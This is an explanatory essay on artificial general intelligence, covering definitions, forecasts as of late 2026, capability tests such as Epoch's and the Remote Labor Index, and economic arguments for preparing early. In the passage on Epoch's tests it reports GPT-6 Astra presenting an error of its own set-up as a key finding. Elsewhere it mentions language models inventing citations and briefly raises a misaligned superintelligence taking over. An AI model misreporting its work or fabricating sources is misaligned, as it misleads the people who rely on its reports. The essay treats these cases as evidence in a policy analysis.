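# Why the possibility of artificial general intelligence matters before it is achieved

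## What is AGI, and how uncertain is its arrival?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defined AGI similarly in its founding charter. Nobody knows when AGI will exist. Some researchers reject the concept outright, and some people think the best models of late 2026 already come close to it.

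An event that may never happen can still matter in advance, because it may be worth preparing for and people may already be acting on the expectation of it. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* recommends that the President of the European Commission order an AGI preparedness report now, although it claims only that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It also notes that the United States has restricted semiconductor exports to China as part of a policy that treats leadership in AI as essential to national security. Those controls already affect trade, whether or not AGI arrives.

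### What the terms mean

Most definitions of AGI concern performance at work, but they differ on how much work and what kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the US research organisation RAND, refers to "most economically valuable work" and leaves out the word "cognitive". Read strictly, that includes plumbing and nursing. RAND Europe limits AGI to cognitive work. It notes that present systems cannot reliably fold laundry, a failure that counts against their being AGI only under the broader definition.

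In *AI*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, Upadhyaya (2026) defines AGI as systems that reason, remember and plan well enough to match or beat human professionals across "multiple domains" without continuous human direction. This definition requires more independence than RAND's but less breadth, since "multiple" may mean far fewer than "most".

Surveys of AI researchers use two stricter terms. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that the same is true of every occupation. A model that matched people at 90% of office work, but at twice the cost, could count as AGI and still fall well short of both definitions.

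Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its design. A system that automated only scientific research might be transformative without being AGI, while an AGI that hardly anyone used would not be transformative. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Since September 2026, however, the US government has used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the term may not have this narrower meaning in official US documents.

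### How the wording moves the date

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. It was probably the largest survey of AI researchers up to then, and Katja Grace and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025. Respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. A different group was asked about full automation of labour, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

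That is a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the wording of the questions does not support this explanation. As VentureBeat reported, an occupation counted as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", even if no employer had made the switch. In the 2022 round, which had mostly the same questions, AI Impacts told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" when answering the question about high-level machine intelligence.

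An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the forecast dates for the two should be close together. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a machine doing any given task than a machine being a surgeon. Most of the seven-decade gap seems to come from how respondents interpreted the question, so it should not be read as a forecast of the delay between the technology and its use.

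The medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's three points and combined the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* When the answers to both questions are pooled with equal weight, the median expert thinks it 20% likely that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Individuals disagree far more than these medians suggest. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 a chance of 1% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Even within a single definition, a change of framing can shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

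### Capability, deployment and change in society

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between capability, deployment and change in society. This distinction does not explain the survey, but it is sound, and much confusion about AGI comes from treating the three as one. Suppose that in 2028 a model has the capability to do all of a tax accountant's job under test conditions. Firms would still have to buy the model, connect it to their records, learn where it fails and decide who signs the return, so deployment might take until well into the 2030s. Changes in what accountants earn, how many people train as accountants and how governments collect tax would come later still.

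Two people who agree on every fact can still give dates for AGI that are twenty years apart, if the earlier date is for the first demonstration and the later one is for when AGI has noticeably changed the economy.

Which stage matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues advise tying security measures to capability and letting workforce policy respond to observed effects in the labour market. This is presumably because a model that can help break into computer networks is dangerous as soon as one hostile group has it. Accountants, by contrast, won't lose work to a model that can do their job until employers start using it.

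### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

In the AI field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Over the past five years, timelines from every major forecasting method have shortened.

Of the available forecasts, surveys of researchers put AGI furthest away. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in 2016 and had hardly moved by 2022, when it was 2059 or 2060, depending on the write-up. By the next survey, fourteen months later in October 2023, it had moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for full automation of labour had moved 48 years earlier, from 2164. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites the mathematics forecasts from a newer survey of more than 1,000 researchers, conducted in December 2024, but even those answers are now two years old.

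Forecasting platforms, which combine many people's probability estimates, give much earlier dates. Upadhyaya reported that in February 2026 the medians on the platform Metaculus for a weak version of general AI ranged from about 2027 to 2030, depending on the exact definition. At about the same time, Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s. They add that Metaculus forecasts for both "weak" and "strong" AGI have fallen from some fifty years away to about five, counted from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics.

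Models based on computing power also centre on the 2030s. The modeller estimates how much computation it would take to train a system with human-level abilities, projects how fast the supply will grow, and finds the year when supply will be sufficient. Supply is the better measured of the two quantities. RAND Europe estimates that the computation used for training grows about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer gets out of the same computation) about threefold. If both rates held, effective computation would grow about fifteenfold a year. Hardware supply was still growing quickly in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Estimates of how much computation an AGI needs are closer to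 guesswork, because nobody has built one.

*AI 2027* is a detailed forecast scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, their preliminary figure was 75%. At the 65% rate, the transition to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But they expect growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would push the dates back unless AI's own contribution to research made up the difference.

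The heads of AI companies have made bolder predictions than most. Upadhyaya reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks AGI will probably come during President Trump's current term, that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected some form of it in 2026, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said five to ten years. All three lead companies that stand to gain if investors believe them. Experts cited in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a November news report by Croxton (2026), now go further, saying that superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. They worry that AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop.

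### How far to trust them

No AGI forecast has yet reached its target date, as Sarma and colleagues observe, so nobody can tell which forecasters' probabilities to trust. By contrast, we can check a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days by counting how many of those days were wet.

The usual substitute is to forecast scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. But leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Test questions also end up in training data, so a high score may reflect memory or practice.

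The wording of a forecasting question can mislead even the people who wrote it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict what share of them would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity, but corrected the text after criticism.

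Sarma and colleagues nonetheless draw some confidence from the forecasts because separate methods have produced shifts in the same direction. This agreement is some evidence, though perhaps weaker than they suggest. Survey respondents, platform users and modellers follow the same news and read one another, so their errors may well be correlated. Most of the forecasts assume that investment and technical progress will continue, but AI research has had long "winters" in which both dwindled. A forecast can also affect the outcome, for instance by attracting money to AI research.

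A short record of forecasts now provides some evidence against these doubts. In March 2025 Todd, a writer on AI, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing the hype of AI chief executives. In October 2026 Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events) did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders expected slightly too much, but allowing six to 18 months for what they promised within six would have produced good forecasts.

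Some forecasts were much too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours 80% of the time, but it reached that level in April. Todd attributes part of the error to misreading low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so models can have very low scores on a test shortly before they master it.

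The scoring covers a year and a half and does not include AGI itself. It is good evidence that people who follow AI have recently underestimated how fast measured capability grows. Whether they have also underestimated how soon AGI will arrive depends on how closely the measures track real work. The same forecasters were about right on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd sees none.

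### Mathematics and office work in 2026

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than experts expected. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought AI would take about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each carrying a million-dollar prize. Those who answered in December 2024 expected this around 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds more open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

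The same generation of models cannot yet do an ordinary research job. Epoch AI gives models tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marks the results against the standard it sets for employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six tested met the employee standard, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

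The failures are more informative than the average scores. In a pilot experiment in the October round, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style to copy, but it put so much information in its chart that the chart communicated little. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% does not mean two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have picked up the easier marks and every piece of work would have needed revision. Still, Epoch had to drop the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could already do it, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

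A single organisation's tasks are a small sample, and researchers at a think tank may be unusually hard to please. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using real paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's version of each project is at least as good as the one a professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line, met that standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. A client would still have reason to refuse its work on more than four projects in five.

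AI research is the job that matters most for the idea of a runaway loop. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from Epoch's early tests that AI cannot yet automate this work.

RAND Europe describes this unevenness as a "jagged frontier", in which systems excel where success has clear criteria and struggle where the work depends on tacit knowledge or long planning. A computer can often check whether a proof is correct, for example, but nobody can check a research plan that way. Performance varies even between technical fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics on Epoch's scale but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

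The RAND review of forecasting is itself a fair example of what language models could do in late 2025, when they drafted most of its text. Its human authors supplied the outline and the judgement, and had to remove citations to papers that did not exist.

### Whether AGI is already here

Results like these have led some people to say that AGI is here, or nearly here. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about working with AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Mollick had asked the model to start a profitable business and carry out original academic research, among other things, and Mowshowitz judged the research interesting and useful. "Jagged" means that the model falls short in places, but the term leaves open whether a system that beats experts at many demanding tasks must also be dependable at ordinary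 ones to count as AGI.

The claim is easiest to defend under Upadhyaya's definition. Mathematics and programming already count as two domains, and agents now work for long stretches without direction, though Upadhyaya judged in February 2026 that such systems still fell short of full AGI. Amodei's forecast of "some form" of AGI in 2026 is even looser, and anyone who accepts Mollick's label can say it came true.

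If AGI means a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, it had not arrived by December 2026. AI systems still failed every task at a small research group and fell below a paying client's standard on most freelance projects. High-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to be better and cheaper than humans at every task, is further off still. But the share of freelance projects that meet the standard has risen sixfold since the index began, and forecasters have lately underestimated the pace of progress far more often than they have overestimated it. This assessment therefore applies only as of December 2026.

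## Why prepare before anyone knows whether AGI will come?

Forecasts of AGI disagree by decades, and nobody can yet check which of them are right. A government that waited for the forecasters to agree might still be waiting when AGI arrived. The argument for starting earlier has four premises:

1. AGI has a non-negligible probability of arriving within the period that governments plan for.
2. The stakes are large if it does.
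3. Some useful measures have long lead times. (A lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it in working order.)
4. There is a real chance that clear warning will come too late to put those measures in place.

The conclusion is that it is worth starting on some of those measures now.

The case for starting now is only as strong as the evidence that preparation takes a long time and that warning would come late. Without those two claims, the probability and stakes of AGI show only that someone should prepare at some point.

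The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more loosely that although nobody knows whether AGI is possible, policymakers still have no excuse for failing to take precautions. That is true, but uncertainty alone is not a reason to take them. Whether precautions are worth taking depends on how likely AGI is, what they cost and what they would achieve.

### A model of preparing against waiting

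Suppose a government must choose between preparing for AGI now and waiting. Preparing costs c, and the probability that AGI comes is p. If AGI comes, preparation averts a loss of B. If the government waits and AGI is on its way, it gets a usable warning with probability w, and it then pays c and averts the same loss. Without a warning, it suffers the loss.

Preparing now costs c whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if AGI never comes. If AGI does come, waiting costs c with probability w and B with probability 1 − w. Preparing now is therefore the cheaper choice when

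p > c / (wc + (1 − w)B)

The right-hand side is the threshold that the probability of AGI must exceed. The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. In the table, c is 1 and B is 10.

| Chance of usable warning | Harm from acting prematurely | Probability of AGI needed to justify preparing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10% |
| 0.5 | none | 18% |
| 0.9 | none | 53% |
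| 0.5 | 1 | 36% |

If there is no chance of a warning, preparing early is like buying insurance. The government pays 1 to avoid losing 10, so preparing is worthwhile if the probability of AGI is at least 10%. A 50% chance of a warning raises that threshold to 18%, because half the time the government could have waited to pay until it knew it had to. A 90% chance raises it to 53%, because a government that waits saves its money if AGI never comes and is seldom unprepared if it does. If a warning were certain, there would be no reason to pay early unless AGI were certain too.

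The last row adds a harm of 1 from acting prematurely, such as a badly aimed rule that holds back useful products. This harm equals the cost of preparing, so it doubles the total cost of acting now and raises the bar from 18% to 36%. This assumes that a government that waited until it could see the problem would avoid the harm. If the harm occurred only in futures without AGI, the bar would be 31%.

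The 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. That is above the 36% threshold for preparing but just below the 53% threshold. Two officials could accept the same survey, costs and stakes and still disagree about preparing because one expects a better warning.

B is the loss that preparation would avert, which may be far less than the whole loss. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 and preparation would prevent 1% of it, B is 10. A warning is usable only if it leaves enough time to act. Two years' notice gives a government enough time for a measure that takes one year, but not for a treaty that takes four. The model therefore has to be run separately for each measure, and it can be better to start on the treaty now and leave the quicker measure for later.

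Recent experience does not suggest that w is close to 1. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, yet policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones, as Sarma and colleagues note. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worry that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. However, the examination and benchmark results were public, so a government with staff able to interpret them could have treated them as warnings.

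This makes better monitoring worth paying for. If the probability of AGI is 30% and the chance of warning is 50%, the government should prepare now, at a cost of 1. If monitoring raised the chance of warning to 90%, the government could wait instead, at an expected cost of 0.57. Monitoring would then be worth up to 43% of the cost of preparing.

The model leaves out the possibility that AGI arrives before preparations are finished. A measure that takes five years to put in place prevents no harm if AGI arrives in three. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if the most aggressive forecasts from AI companies are right. They take this as a reason to begin immediately and to favour measures that can be carried out quickly.

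### Option value and irreversibility

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced this form of the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, for cases such as a wilderness that a developer could build on but never restore. Economists usually call it "quasi-option value" because "option value" already had another meaning.

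Suppose a proposed dam has an even chance of gaining 6 or losing 4, depending on how much people turn out to value the valley it would flood. Building it now gains 1 on average. Waiting a year to find out, and building only if the dam would bring a gain, gains 3 on average. The difference, 2, is the option value of waiting. Even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk, it can justify postponing a project that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, provided they learn something during the year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the opportunity to gather new information as a necessary condition for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

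This reasoning supports caution about some uses of AI, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), because nobody can recall the copies. But it also supports caution about regulation, which can be hard to reverse. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) points out that the two kinds of irreversibility work in opposite directions. A power company cannot recover the money it spent on scrubbers to clean its smoke if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But there is also a reason to act, because pollution that has built up in a lake may never clear.

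In Pindyck's simplest model, the policy is permanent and its whole cost is sunk. Uncertainty about future damage then raises the level of damage at which acting becomes worthwhile by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ falls as uncertainty grows. With an interest rate of 4%, no trend in the damage and volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the damage must be twice as bad as an ordinary cost-benefit test would require. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to act later in this model, although people often cite it as a reason to act sooner. The result depends on the policy being impossible to undo. Pindyck also describes a model by Charles Kolstad in which faster learning favours larger initial emissions cuts if the policy has no sunk cost. When some of the cost is sunk, faster learning can favour either larger or smaller initial cuts.

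For AGI, then, it matters which mistakes would be harder to correct. Calling a mistake "irreversible" does not settle this, because any loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs in only one direction, as Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. An online essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on whether an action's effects would fade by themselves and whether people could undo them. By this test, a government team that evaluates AI models is easy to reverse, since ministers can close it at the end of a budget year. A licensing system is harder to undo, because officials and licensed companies will defend it, and human extinction is the least reversible outcome.

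Waiting can also reduce the total benefit of an action or make it too late to act, as the same essay points out.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to learn more is useful only if we can still act on what we learn. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, firms and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early years of motoring that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

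MacAskill and Moorhouse call the risk of waiting the "evidence dilemma", a term from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Anyone who waits for certainty about rapid AI progress will have no time left to prepare. They compare this to buying home insurance when smoke is already coming under the kitchen door.

The comparison is fair about timing but makes preparation look more reliable than it is. Home insurance pays for a fire whatever started it, while a rule covers only the harms its drafters thought of. A commission that had acted decisively on motor cars would have tarred the roads and done nothing about exhaust fumes. In the model, acting early risks a small B, because the effort may go to the wrong problem, and acting late risks a small w. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, that favours general abilities, such as testing models and responding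 to emergencies, over detailed early rules.

### What to leave to later, better AI

Another argument for waiting is that AI itself will get better at solving these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this objection seriously because they expect AI to improve quickly. They think an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over research and drives a century of technological progress in under a decade, is more likely than not this century. Under their demanding definition, AGI must outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

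One objection to broader preparation is that only alignment, which means making a superintelligence pursue the goals its makers intended, is worth working on now. The argument is that a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over and all other preparations will have been wasted, while an aligned one will handle the remaining problems better than people could today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. The head of a government or an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to seize power. Nobody else could then use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the same person would control it. AI might also become able to distort public debate before it can help govern it.

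Some opportunities will also close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which may influence how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A few deals can be made only before anyone knows who will lead in AI.

Institutions also take years to build, and faster advice from AI would not necessarily speed them up. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. Even if an AI had read the trial data in a minute, the regulator would still have had to wait out the notice period. Political terms also last for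 years, as does the training officials would need to make good decisions during rapid change.

Work done now can also make better AI useful sooner. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, US and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. Changing the procurement and security rules takes time, and a delay of a few months could matter a great deal if progress were very fast. Governments could postpone other problems, for example by agreeing that nobody will send missions to settle other star systems until there has been time to consult better AI on how to govern them.

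MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that waiting is right in several cases. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, spending more on searching for drug candidates by hand will help until then but matter little afterward. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technologies that shape human preferences, which they expect to arrive late in an intelligence explosion. They still want a few people to develop expertise in these areas, in case the technologies affect more urgent problems.

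The point that institutions are slow is the most secure part of this reply, because it holds even if AI progress is gradual. The claim that some dangers will come before their remedies depends on the order in which AI gains different abilities, which nobody knows. A space treaty that lasts for 60 years shows that early rules can endure, but a bad treaty could last just as long. If there is no intelligence explosion, people will have more time to use each generation of AI to help solve problems, so leaving problems until later becomes more attractive.

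### How much to spend

Jones (2025), a Stanford economist, estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* what it would be worth spending to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

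In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The baseline assumptions are these:

- The risk is 1% over ten years if nobody spends anything on reducing it.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

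The result is so high because life is worth far more than a year's consumption. After discounting, and allowing for people being ten years older when the risk arrives, Jones values an average American's remaining life at about 120 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1% risk to it is therefore worth 0.6 of a year's income. Even when Jones halves the initial risk to 0.5%, the best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP a year. When he gives weight to one future generation the size of the present population, the baseline figure rises to 29.5%.

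Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

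The least certain input is how effective the spending would be. Jones has no data to estimate what spending a year's GDP would achieve, and assumes a value instead. If spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best amount is zero. An average of 8.1% of US GDP would be almost $7,000 per person per year, and it is hard to see how anyone could spend that much on AI safety without wasting most of it.

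Jones also assumes that AI will be developed, and the model leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. The 1% is the risk from AI, so a reader who thinks AGI is unlikely has to include that doubt in the figure. For example, a 20% chance of AGI and a 5% chance that it would be fatal multiply to 1%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave higher figures for existential risk, with medians of 5% or 10% depending on the question. The model gives good reason to spend something if spending reduces the risk at all, but its percentages are too sensitive to guesses to serve as a budget.

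### How fast to adopt

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology that might turn out to be harmful. They call a technology transformative if every sector can use it and it makes output grow faster. This is a weaker condition than requiring it to change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one. There is some chance that the new one will lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is going to happen, it happens after 20 years on average. The estimated chance falls to about 8% after 20 uneventful years and about 3% after 40. The best plan is to adopt the new technology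 first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then speed up adoption as confidence in its safety grows.

Their example assumes that half the sectors could not switch back and that damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

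Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly when its potential damage is large relative to output. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's power. Another is that when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of the total benefit lies far ahead, so a few years' delay would lose far less than a permanent disaster would. When the potential damage is small relative to output, faster growth is a reason to adopt more quickly.

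In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use by sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

All this depends on the model's assumption that society finds out whether the technology is dangerous simply by letting time pass, however few sectors use it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines what happens if harms come to light only through use. Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but, if it proves harmful, also does damage of 3 in each, and ignore discounting. Without any chance to learn, AI is worth adopting only if the probability of harm is below a third. If full use in the first period would reveal the harm, and people could then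 stop, it is worth adopting at any probability below a half, because finding out can justify risking a loss in the first period.

Gans finds that when adoption cannot be reversed, someone who began as an optimist should slow down, while a pessimist may have reason to allow some early use in order to learn. Whether learning requires use is an old question in this literature. Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information about the consequences of development would arrive whether or not anyone built anything.

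Each assumption fits some of the harms from AI. A laboratory can test whether a model helps with making a weapon, but it cannot easily test whether years of using AI in schools will leave students less motivated, which is one of Gans's examples. Learning through use, however, requires the harm to be small enough to recover from. If a system escaped human control for good, people would have no later chance to apply what they had learned.

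Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about how fast to proceed with AI, which is a narrower question than whether to prepare. Gans proposes investing early in ways to limit harm, including cyber-security, social security and tools against misinformation, and describes this as a form of insurance. A government could do all of this without slowing AI.

### Opportunity cost and premature rules

Many people who favour early preparation argue that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument and then criticise it. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the result could be chaotic regulation and dangerous systems without safeguards. If it does not arrive until 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s has only invested early in experts, testing and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

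This comparison understates the downsides of preparing. Money and skilled people assigned to AGI are not available for present problems. Some precautions would also delay the benefits of AI, including medical advances that could save lives. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that would raise growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People with one standard attitude to risk (logarithmic utility) would accept a 33% chance of extinction in return for the extra growth. More cautious people, for whom additional consumption soon loses its value, would accept 2% or less. But if the AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even quite cautious people would accept about 25%, because for an individual, death from cancer is as bad as death from AI. These figures exclude future generations, and anyone who values them should accept much less risk.

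Premature rules are a related danger. Sarma and colleagues warn that the cost of compliance favours large companies over start-ups, and that obstacles to open-source development could concentrate power in a few leading laboratories. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with billions in revenue can easily pay it, but a start-up with twenty employees may have to close. The remaining companies then have a reason to defend the rule even if its original purpose disappears, which makes the mistake harder to reverse.

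Even the prospect of a rule can do harm by discouraging invention. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended. Some of the abandoned work may have been unsafe, but nobody can count the useful inventions that were never made. Because such losses are diffuse and delayed, they easily get too little weight.

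Sarma and colleagues add that, taken to extremes, the asymmetry can justify almost any amount of spending. However much a government already spends, someone can point to the size of the catastrophe and ask for more. This objection is right about arguments that compare a programme's cost with everything at stake. A government should instead compare the cost of each additional unit of preparation with the additional expected loss it would avert. If each unit costs 1, and the first averts an expected loss of 3, the second 1.2 and the third 0.5, the government should buy two units and stop, however large the remaining danger is. Spending is also limited in Jones's model because each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before.

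Opportunity cost and the harm from acting too early therefore mean that AGI must be more probable to justify preparing, but they do not defeat the argument for it. Both objections are strongest against binding restrictions and weakest against hiring and training experts.

### Pascal's mugging

A deeper objection concerns very small probabilities. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for money and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. The passer-by thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the stranger raises the reward until its value multiplied by its tiny probability exceeds the money in the passer-by's wallet. Anyone who always maximises expected value, and sets no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, seems obliged to pay.

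The model of preparing against waiting has the same weakness. With an even chance of warning and a cost of 1, raising B from 10 to 10 million lowers the probability of AGI needed to justify preparing from 18% to one in five million. If B includes all the people who might ever live, almost any probability is enough. The same reasoning can also be used against preparing, because there is some tiny probability that preparing would itself cause the catastrophe, for example by starting a race between states. With unlimited stakes, the decision would depend on comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

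The case for preparing avoids the Pascal's mugging objection only if it relies on ordinary probabilities and limited stakes. Jones doesn't discuss the objection, but his model meets both conditions because it uses a risk of 1% and counts only people who are already alive. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best level of spending falls to zero once the risk drops below about a quarter of 1%. Governments routinely plan for unlikely disasters. Sarma and colleagues say that a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11, 2001, would deserve comprehensive planning even if people thought it unlikely.

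The case for preparing, however, depends on how much preparation changes the probability, and that change can be much smaller than the risk itself. In Jones's baseline, a national programme lowers the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is well within the range that safety regulators deal with. A single donor or researcher might change it by less than one in a billion. Someone who distrusts decisions based on such tiny chances can support a government programme and still doubt the case for a personal donation, without contradiction.

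### Which versions survive

The mere possibility of AGI is not enough reason for governments to prepare. Without an estimate of how likely AGI is, the same argument would apply equally to an alien invasion. Unlimited stakes would not justify unlimited precaution either.

Whether to slow the adoption of AI in general is unsettled, and the answer probably depends on the use. The case for slowing it is strong if the harms are large, permanent and detectable without widespread use, but weak if people discover harms mainly by using AI and can stop when they do, or if delay postpones major medical advances.

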